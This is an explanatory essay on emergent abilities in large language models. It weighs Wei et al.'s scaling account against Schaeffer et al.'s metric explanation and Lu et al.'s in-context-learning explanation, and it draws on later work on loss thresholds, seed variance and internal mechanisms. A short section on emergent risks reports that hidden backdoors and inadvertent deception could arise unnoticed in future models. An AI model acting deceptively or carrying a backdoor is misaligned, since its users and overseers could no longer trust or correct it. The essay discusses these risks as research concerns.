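# Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych on emergent abilities: how their in-context learning argument relates to Wei et al. and Schaeffer et al.

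## What Wei et al. claimed about emergent abilities

In research on large language models, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and large models have. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing up to a certain size and far better beyond it. They attributed the jumps to scale, without claiming to know how scale produced them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, looked at many of the same curves and attributed the jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (preprint 2023, published at a leading computational linguistics conference in 2024) attributed them to the models' use of examples in the prompt, and concluded that such models pose no existential threat to humanity.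 Two of these colleagues have spoken publicly about the paper, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, and Iryna Gurevych, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt who led the team. In the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), Tayyar Madabushi called the fear of unexpected and dangerous new abilities "not valid", and Gurevych added that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all".

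### Training, scale and prompting

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually follows in a text, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network, also known as weights) to make the right token slightly more probable. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens. A model with only this training and no later tuning is a base model. Nobody has trained it specifically to do sums or answer exam questions, so any ability it has at these tasks came from learning to predict text.

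Scale means the size of a model and of its training. Researchers measure it in parameters or in training compute, which they count in arithmetic operations called FLOPs. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train; the smallest GPT-3 model has 125 million and took about 2 × 10²⁰. Developers usually increased parameters and compute together, so plotting results against either gives much the same curve. By 2022 researchers also knew that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as scale grows, over more than seven orders of magnitude, so sudden jumps on particular tasks were surprising.

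To make a base model perform a task, one has to phrase the task as text for the model to continue. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) popularised this method and supplied its vocabulary in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples followed by an unsolved case. For example, it might contain three film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth with no label. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no examples. When a model completes a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, it is doing in-context learning. Despite the name, Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training.

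Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. After it, a model responds to a plain request without needing examples.

The last concept needed is the random baseline, the score a model would get by guessing. It is 25% on a test with four options per question, 50% on a yes-or-no test, and nearly zero when the model has to write out the answer to a sum. In this literature, saying that a model lacks an ability means that it scores at that baseline.

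### The definition

Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and it "is present in larger models", and inferred that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They took the general idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson on how large systems behave in ways that are not apparent from their parts. Researchers who study complex systems also use the word in a stricter sense. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve it for systems that reorganise internally so that a new and simpler description is enough to predict them. A jump on a benchmark is not, by itself, evidence of such a reorganisation.

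Schaeffer and colleagues later split the claim into two properties, sharpness and unpredictability, which are useful labels although Wei and colleagues did not use them in this way. Sharpness means that the score stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. How sharp the curve is depends on which model sizes were trained. The GPT-3 family goes from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion with nothing in between, and Google's PaLM goes from 62 billion to 540 billion. Jason Wei, the lead author, responded to this objection in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He allowed that a finer series of models might well show a continuous rise, but said that the rise still could not be predicted from the flat stretch before it.

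Unpredictability is the property that matters for forecasting, but the definition establishes only that extrapolating the smaller models' scores will miss the jump, because those scores are at chance. Other measurements of the smaller models might still have made the jump predictable. Wei and colleagues also used the word in a looser sense, to mean that nobody knows everything a given model can do, because its developers didn't deliberately train it on these tasks and nobody has tested every possible task.

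Wei and colleagues mainly tested models with few-shot prompts. They counted an ability to perform a task "via few-shot prompting" as emergent when the score was random up to a certain scale and well above random after it. Because the prompts included examples, a rise in the score could mean that the larger model was better at addition or that it was better at using the worked sums in the prompt, and the curve does not distinguish between the two. Brown and colleagues had already seen that larger models make better use of examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores as the models grew. On four-digit addition, the full GPT-3 scored 4.0% with no examples, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. But the full model with no examples still did better at arithmetic than any of the smaller versions with several, so size seems to have improved more than the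 use of the prompt. Lu and colleagues later started from this ambiguity.

### The curves of 2022

The models behind these results date from 2020 to 2022. Their scores are now outdated, but they are still the evidence that the dispute is about.

The original example was arithmetic. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then began to improve at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, with the 13-billion-parameter model. Google's LaMDA began to improve only at 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters. But according to Brown and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model still got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time and every other kind of sum less than 10% of the time, while the full model reached 80.2% on three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in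 Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came between the 13-billion-parameter model and one more than thirteen times as large.

The full model was probably not just repeating sums from its training data. Brown and colleagues searched that data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which is a calculation error.

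MMLU is a set of 57 multiple-choice tests in subjects such as history, law and mathematics. The average scores of models from the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families (the latter two from DeepMind) were no better than guessing up to about 10²² FLOPs, or roughly 10 billion parameters. At 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs they were much better. The threshold is only roughly known, because the largest Gopher model used about forty times as much compute as the second largest.

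The case that best supports unpredictability is Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where chance is 50%, and several rewordings of the prompt did not help. Chinchilla did no better than chance either. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected the problem was its design, which processes text in one direction only, and proposed a model that processes it in both. But more scale turned out to be enough. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times GPT-3's compute, scored above chance without that design change.

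Wei and colleagues also called a technique emergent if it brings no benefit, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOPs, or around 100 billion parameters. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Wei and Tay, 2022) reported that the largest PaLM, prompted this way, solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems; Berti and colleagues cite 96.4% for a model released two years later. In one early experiment, instruction tuning lowered scores in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised them at around 100 billion. Training a model to write down its intermediate results had a much lower threshold, and began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters.

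Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200, and 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The rest are prompting techniques and single results from other papers. The BIG-Bench labels depend on judgement, since two of the paper's authors sorted the tasks by hand and acknowledged that "near-random" has no exact boundary. Many other BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly with scale, and on dozens no model beat chance. Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task were most likely to be emergent. Surprisingly, arithmetic and mathematics had a rather low share of emergent tasks.

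### What the authors conceded

Wei and colleagues anticipated much of the later criticism in their paper. They wrote that there were few compelling explanations of why abilities emerge as they do. They offered only the intuitions that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and that a test of knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts.

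Wei et al. also warned that the scoring could mislead. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer only if all of it is right, so a model that gets all but one digit of a long sum scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. Such scoring can hide gradual progress until it appears all at once.

To check, they took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped and measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, even if its answer is still wrong. On all six tasks, the loss fell steadily at scales where the ordinary score was still close to random. This is a large concession, because it means that the small models were changing in ways the published curves did not show.

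The loss did not fully explain the jumps in score. On the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss curve had an elbow at the same scale at which the score rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together at first and diverged only around the scale at which accuracy rose. Some of the early improvement in loss therefore probably did not come from the models getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wei et al. attribute it to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities. They also could not use the loss to predict the scale at which the jump would come. Wei repeated this in a later post, where he called it an open question whether any smoother measure could predict the scores people care about.

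Wei et al. also responded to the worry about scoring by noting that performance jumps on classification tasks too. MMLU and Word in Context don't require long answers that one wrong digit would make incorrect, so the strictness of exact match cannot explain the jumps there. They added that performance on three tasks with written answers still jumped under scores that give partial credit. The point about classification is weaker than it first seems, because choosing an option is also scored as all or nothing on each question, and Schaeffer et al. built part of their case on that.

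Wei and colleagues conceded most firmly that no ability is tied to a fixed scale. A parameter threshold therefore applies only to a particular family of models at a particular time. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA at 137 billion and GPT-3 at 175 billion did not, and it had used less training compute than either. The reason may be better data or design details such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to find out. Later models supported the concession. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024.

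### Emergent risks

In a short section on risk in the paper's discussion, Wei and colleagues argued by analogy that if useful abilities can appear without anyone having trained for them, harmful ones could too. They named hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as behaviours that might exist only in future models, or might already exist without anyone having described them.

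The evidence Wei et al. cited was mixed and concerned more ordinary harms. Larger models memorised more of their training data. They could also produce more toxic text, though prompts with examples of helpful and harmless behaviour reduced it. Bias shrank with scale on one benchmark but could grow on another when the context was ambiguous. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat common human falsehoods, but the largest Gopher model did substantially better than chance on a multiple-choice version of the same test. None of this shows a dangerous ability arriving suddenly, and Wei et al. did not say it did. They wrote that such risks matter whether or not they fit the definition of emergence.

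Others drew a stronger conclusion from the definition. If abilities arrive sharply and unpredictably, then developers can learn little about the next model by testing today's, and they could train a dangerous system without having seen any sign of the danger in earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues cited this as a reason the question matters for AI safety, and Lu and colleagues described emergent abilities as a driving force in the debate over existential risk.

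## How the choice of metric can create a jump

Wei and colleagues had noticed that a model's loss on a task could fall steadily while its score stayed at chance. Schaeffer and colleagues built on that kind of observation to explain the jumps quantitatively. In their account, a model's accuracy on each token of an answer improves smoothly as the model gets larger, but its score jumps if the metric gives almost no credit until nearly every token is right. A lesser cause, they add, is that many test sets are too small to show the rare successes of small models.

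### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from the scaling law for text prediction. Suppose that the average loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α, where c is positive and α is negative.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose this form for illustration, and their argument does not depend on it. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability p that the model assigns to the correct token. So p = exp(−loss), which approaches 1 as the model grows.

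Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long, like a sum whose answer has L digits, and that the metric is exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all L right is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens one would have to substitute, add or delete to correct the answer. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer the numbers are:

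| Chance of a correct token (p) | Loss per token | Exact-match accuracy (p^5) | Expected edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.05 |

Edit distance falls in proportion to the error rate on single tokens, while exact-match accuracy barely rises at first. When p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of wrong tokens falls from 3.5 to 2.5, but exact-match accuracy only rises from 0.2% to 3%, and both values are hard to distinguish from zero on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. Raising p further to 0.9 brings exact-match accuracy to 59%.

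Since p^L equals exp(−L × loss), making the answer five times as long has the same effect as multiplying the loss by five. If loss follows a power law in model size, this is the same as shrinking the model by a constant factor. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the five-token curve therefore has the same shape as the one-token curve but lies further to the right, so accuracy rises later but no more steeply. Whether a plot shows a flat line and then a jump, or only a gentle approach to the ceiling, depends on which part of the curve the tested models cover.

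Multiple-choice tests have no long answer, but each question is still scored as either right or wrong. The model is right if it gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising the correct one's probability from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. But this explains a jump on one question better than a jump on a whole test. A test score averages over many questions, so it jumps only if the correct option becomes the most probable on many of them at about the same scale.

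The second cause is the limited resolution of small tests. A test of 100 questions can only measure accuracy in steps of 1%. A model with p = 0.3 should get about one five-token answer in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on 100 questions, and the researcher will record the ability as absent. On a test of 10,000 questions, the same model would get about 24 right. A third factor, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that researchers have tested too few of the larger model sizes to see the shape of the rise.

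Schaeffer et al. admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but they keep it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. A model that misreads one of the numbers in a sum will probably get several digits wrong together. If all errors clustered like this, a model with p = 0.8 would get 80% of its answers entirely right instead of 33%, and exact match would rise as smoothly as p. The appendix also assumes the same error rate for every token, which they call empirically false, and takes a step that "would make most mathematicians cry". So the derivation shows how smooth progress could produce a jump, but whether it produced the published jumps is an empirical question.

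### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family because outsiders could query the models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt, and scored the outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. Under token edit distance, it improved gradually with size, and the distance grew roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as L(1 − p) predicts. Because the outputs were the same, this difference came entirely from the scoring.

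Schaeffer et al. then generated more test questions so they could measure accuracy more finely. Every model now scored above chance, even on exact match, and accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because p^L predicted that pattern and because the claim that smaller models lack the ability was false for these sums.

Berti and colleagues object that Schaeffer and colleagues switched to a logarithmic vertical axis for the larger test, which makes almost any rise look smooth. On answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rises from below 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. They also find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues claim, and note that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical test for the match between the formula and the data. Four models are also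 few for judging smoothness, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. The extra data do show that the small models' accuracy was above zero, but the rise is just as large.

Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance itself, because it rewards answers that look like the correct one, which may have little to do with arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but is only one edit away. Wei made a related objection in his reply to the mirage argument. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants only 38, and that any rule for giving 37 partial credit would be arbitrary.

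These are good reasons not to use edit distance to decide whether a model can add. They are weaker objections to the explanation of the jump, which requires only that edit distance track how often single tokens are right. Wei accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under softer metrics. He mainly disputes that this makes the jump in the useful score unimportant, and the jump does matter to anyone who has to rely on the answers. He also mentions tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before suddenly improving. Changing the metric is unlikely to smooth those curves, because p^L cannot fall while p rises steadily.

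### BIG-Bench, LaMDA and vision models

Most other models with reported jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published scores on BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in the model, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They measured this with the BIG-Bench project's emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change in score between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared change). They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Wei's hand-labelled list had emergence under 4 of the 39, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

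The count depends on the threshold for the emergence score. According to Berti and colleagues, a task had to score above 100 to qualify. They give the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. They would also accept emergence scores between 20 and 100, but their example would still fall short. The 92% figure avoids this problem because it comes from hand labels, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics overall.

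Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility that some jumps are flukes. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and with that many combinations a few will look emergent by chance. (They put the total at about a million, though their figures multiply to 88,000.)

Schaeffer et al. could repeat the rescoring for LaMDA because its outputs were public. When they computed the Brier score for tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jumps disappeared. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raise a more serious objection here. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they point out that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on A gets a Brier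 score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75, even though it is no better at telling which answer is right.

Only improvement beyond 0.75 is therefore evidence of ability on such a test. Du and colleagues calculated the corresponding baselines for the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options, and found that only the largest model did better than guessing. If that assumption is right, the smooth curve mostly reflects small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. Wei and colleagues had likewise found that some of the early improvement in LaMDA's loss came from less extreme probabilities.

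In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues instead created jumps by changing the metric, using vision models for which they knew of no reported jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct seemed to appear suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy, which became a jump when the metric required several characters in a row to be right. The experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how often this happened with language models.

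### How much the authors claim

In the limitations section of the published paper, Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages produced by the analysis. They add that they had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and that human judgement of what counts as a good answer might have a threshold. They also accept that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others are products of the metric.

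In a preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The final text weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities", which is the version the tests support. The paper won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the stronger claim spread with news of the award. In an announcement from HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer himself said that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

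### Thresholds under continuous metrics

The first step in the derivation is the weakest. The derivation requires loss on the tokens of one kind of answer to fall as smoothly as the scaling law predicts, but the scaling law describes average loss over all the text a model trains on, which Du and colleagues note is a different quantity. Loss varies between documents, so the average can fall smoothly even if a model makes no progress on exam questions for a long time while it improves at everything else.

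Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against pre-training loss. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens during training. At a given loss, small and large models scored about the same, although the small ones had to train longer to reach it. Loss was therefore a better guide to performance than size or compute.

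On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Under both, performance still became better than guessing only at the same threshold.

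They propose to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. The older definition is a special case. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss falls predictably with model size, so a threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size. The figure of 2.2 does not apply more widely, because loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. They did not test continuous metrics on GSM8K, which requires a written answer and is closer to the arithmetic that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

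Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve more than a jump, since scores climb gradually once the loss is below the threshold. Of the two properties that Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished, this gives weak support for sharpness and good support for unpredictability, because the results from before the threshold form a flat line whichever metric is used.

The more recent *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that capabilities arise sharply both during training and across model sizes, even when the measure is the probability of the correct token. The mirage explanation assumes that this probability, p, changes smoothly. The researchers also made a capability appear early by intervening on a few attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. This suggests that the model had been missing a specific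 mechanism.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to a grammatical sentence and to a matching ungrammatical one. For most of the grammatical phenomena studied, the gap between the two probabilities widened during the same part of training in which accuracy rose. Different phenomena improved at different times, while the overall training loss fell smoothly. Berti and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found an abrupt transition with model size in how well models learned the facts. The transition remained when they measured validation loss, which is continuous.

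An average can change smoothly even when the things it averages change suddenly. Michaud and colleagues have suggested that a model learns many separate skills, each abruptly, and that thousands of these small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues called this a very interesting hypothesis and left it open. Some of the newer evidence, however, comes from single models during training, whereas Wei and colleagues' claim was about models of different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the metric explains some of the reported cases but not others, which seems right.

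### Differences between training runs

Almost all of these curves have one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times. The runs at each size differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one task, with 200 runs at each size, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards, and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

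At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and the average accuracy of those runs mostly did too. But the most common result jumped, because at some point successful runs outnumbered failed ones. A researcher with a single run at each size might therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on chance.

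Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups. They replaced it with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the groups remained. They also found a real minimum size in one series of models, where no run with fewer than three layers succeeded but a group of successful runs appeared at three layers. Most runs succeeded only once the models were larger still, so a published curve may jump at a size well above the smallest at which a model can learn the task.

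To get closer to real language models, they took Qwen2.5 with 500 million parameters, reset part of its final layers at random and continued its training, 80 times for each mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the runs scored close to zero. With 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%, though it still scored below the original model. The split appeared again when they used a continuous measure of loss. But the groups differed mainly in whether the model had relearned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability. Nobody has repeated the experiment with full training runs of large models.

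Schaeffer and colleagues looked for smooth progress in each model's accuracy on single tokens. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a given model has either learned the task or it hasn't, but the probability that a training run will succeed changes smoothly.

According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 existing models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. The curves were continuous and often wavy. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores then declined on three of the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this gradual emergence. Their analysis helps correct conclusions drawn from a few famous models, but it is weak evidence about whether performance jumps within a particular model family. Wei and colleagues conceded that thresholds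 differ between families, so pooling thousands of models with different designs and training data would produce a gradual curve even if every family had a sharp one.

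## How Lu et al. attribute the abilities to in-context learning

Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, changed the conditions under which the models answered, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had kept the models' answers and changed the scoring. Wei and colleagues had mostly tested models with solved examples in the prompt, and many of the models people used by 2023 had also been instruction-tuned. Lu and colleagues tested models without solved examples or instruction tuning to see which abilities stayed above the random baseline.

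### Removing the examples and the tuning

Lu and colleagues exclude instruction tuning because it is training on tasks. They compare it to training a model on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the model then does well on new pairs of sentences, it has a real ability, but not an emergent one, because it was trained to do this. It will probably still do badly on tasks that need logical reasoning.

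Lu et al. object to including examples in the prompt because the examples show the model what to do. They argue that a few-shot score measures what a model can do when shown how, which may differ from what it is inherently capable of. Models can follow examples even when these contradict the usual meaning of the words. If every good film review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every bad one "positive", a model can reverse the label on the next review too.

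Berti and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, and that base models given a plain question without examples did only marginally better than guessing on all but two. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which a model can answer from memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of how language works. Both fit the conclusion of Lu and colleagues, who accept that models remember facts and become more proficient in language, and deny only that anything like reasoning emerges.

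The result is a little hard to reconcile with GPT-3's performance on arithmetic. The full base model did better at sums without examples than the smaller versions did with them, so at least some of the skill grew with scale even without examples in the prompt.

### Implicit in-context learning

Instruction-tuned models solve many tasks without examples in the prompt, which is a difficulty for Lu and colleagues' argument. According to Lu and colleagues, the usual explanation is that a large model can already reason and that instruction tuning makes it possible to communicate problems to it. They propose instead that tuning teaches the model to map an instruction to the form that in-context learning needs, so that the model uses the same mechanism as it would with examples. They call this implicit in-context learning.

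Lu et al. illustrate their theory with the question "What is 920214*2939?". In their account, a tuned model treats the question roughly as if it came at the end of a list of solved multiplications, such as 120012 × 5893939 = 707343407268. They call this example naive and simplistic. They do not claim that the model explicitly constructs such a list, and they leave the actual mechanism to future work.

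Even so, the theory leaves much open. In the illustration, the model can infer from a list of solved multiplications that it should multiply, but it still has to work out the new product. Lu and colleagues call this step "relatively straightforward" for a very large model. Yet GPT-3 got most four-digit additions wrong even with examples, and multiplying a six-digit number is much harder.

To decide between the two theories, Lu and colleagues compared two very different models. They gave no examples to Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned version of T5, and gave examples to a GPT model without instruction tuning. They argue that if the models were reasoning, the two would be unlikely to solve the same subset of tasks, whereas if both relied on in-context learning, the subsets should overlap. They found a significant overlap.

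The overlap could instead be due to task difficulty, since any two competent models will tend to solve the easier tasks, whatever mechanism each uses. It would be better evidence if it were larger than difficulty alone would produce. It is also unclear why reasoning should lead models to solve different subsets of tasks, since two models that could both reason would presumably both solve the tasks that require it.

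Lu and colleagues also cite models' failures as evidence that models can't reason. Models invent facts, depend on careful wording of the prompt, and sometimes reach a right answer through contradictory steps. But this argument treats reasoning as all or nothing. People who can reason also misremember facts and misread questions, and a model might reason badly, or only some of the time.

They rely on the same argument for GPT-4, which they did not test because OpenAI had not released its base version. They expected their findings to hold because GPT-4 also hallucinated and contradicted itself. Berti and colleagues doubt that the findings apply to later models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of doctoral-level science questions. The experiments concern base models, and o3 has had extensive further training, so its score does not refute them. The score is harder to reconcile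 with the University of Bath announcement, which called it "highly unlikely" that these models would gain complex reasoning skills as they grew.

### How the three papers fit together

| | What the researchers varied | Where they place the cause of the jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | The scale of the model | Scale, by unknown means |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | The metric, with the model's outputs held fixed | The metric, and test sets too small to show rare successes |
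| Lu and colleagues | The examples in the prompt, and whether the model had instruction tuning | In-context learning, with memory and knowledge of language |

Lu and colleagues do not dispute the few-shot curves that Wei and colleagues published. Large models succeeded on those few-shot prompts and small ones did not, which is all the 2022 definition of emergence requires. The two groups disagree about the cause, and about whether an ability that depends on examples in the prompt should be called emergent.

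The explanations of Schaeffer et al. and Lu et al. are independent. A base model might add numbers equally well with and without examples, and its score could still jump with scale because exact match gives no partial credit. A different jump might appear under every metric but disappear when the examples are removed from the prompt. Both explanations could also hold for the same curve, if models gradually get better at using examples and a strict metric makes that improvement appear as a jump.

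### Whether the examples supply the ability

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) doubts that anyone can separate the prompt's contribution from the model's. Havlík finds it unclear what Lu and colleagues would count as "truly" emergent, and infers that the model would have to improve without help from examples. But a model does nothing until it receives an input, so Havlík sees no sense in crediting an ability to the input alone. This seems right as far as it goes. When a small and a large model receive the same examples and only the large one completes the task, the examples cannot be the whole cause.

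A base model might also fail without examples because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. Given only a film review, it may well produce more of the review. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provide some support for this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, although they were not writing about emergence. They found that replacing the labels in few-shot examples with random ones barely lowered the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing which answers are possible, what the input looks like and what format to follow.

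If so, most of the ability was already in the model, and the examples showed it which task to perform. A base model's failure without examples is then weak evidence against reasoning, because the theory that Lu and colleagues reject predicts the same failure. In the experiments with swapped labels, however, the labels clearly did affect the answers. Model size may be part of the reason, as those experiments come from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*.

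Even if in-context learning explains the abilities, its own growth needs explaining. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) summarise the original explanation: in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it reaches a critical point at which they can solve a given task. They cite Niu and colleagues (2025), who studied the Pythia models at several stages of training and found that in-context learning improved with more training and larger size. But a forecaster who knows that it improves still cannot tell where the critical point lies for a task that no model has yet solved, which Wei and colleagues could not predict either.

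In-context learning may also have its own thresholds. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which models had to infer abstract rules from examples, such as whether a sequence has the form ABA or ABB. In models of 2 to 72 billion parameters from three families, some attention heads turned the items into abstract variables, others predicted the next variable, and others converted it back into a token. Four GPT-2 models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust heads for the first step and did poorly. Berti and colleagues take this to mean that the mechanism appears only beyond some threshold of scale or training data. The experiments also blur the contrast between in-context learning and reasoning, because many people would describe inferring a rule and applying it to unfamiliar symbols as reasoning.

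### Instructions and examples inside the model

Implicit in-context learning is a claim that models use shared mechanisms to handle examples and instructions, and researchers can look for those mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models the same tasks through either examples or instructions. For instance, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals, or it might just instruct the model to map a country to its capital.

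For each form, they looked for the attention heads that mattered most. They recorded each head's average output on prompts the model answered correctly. Then they inserted that output into the model while it processed an uninformative prompt, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. Researchers call the sum of the 20 most effective heads' outputs a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal activity can make it perform the task without instructions or examples. With vectors taken from instructions, accuracy in the best models rose from below 20% to above 50%.

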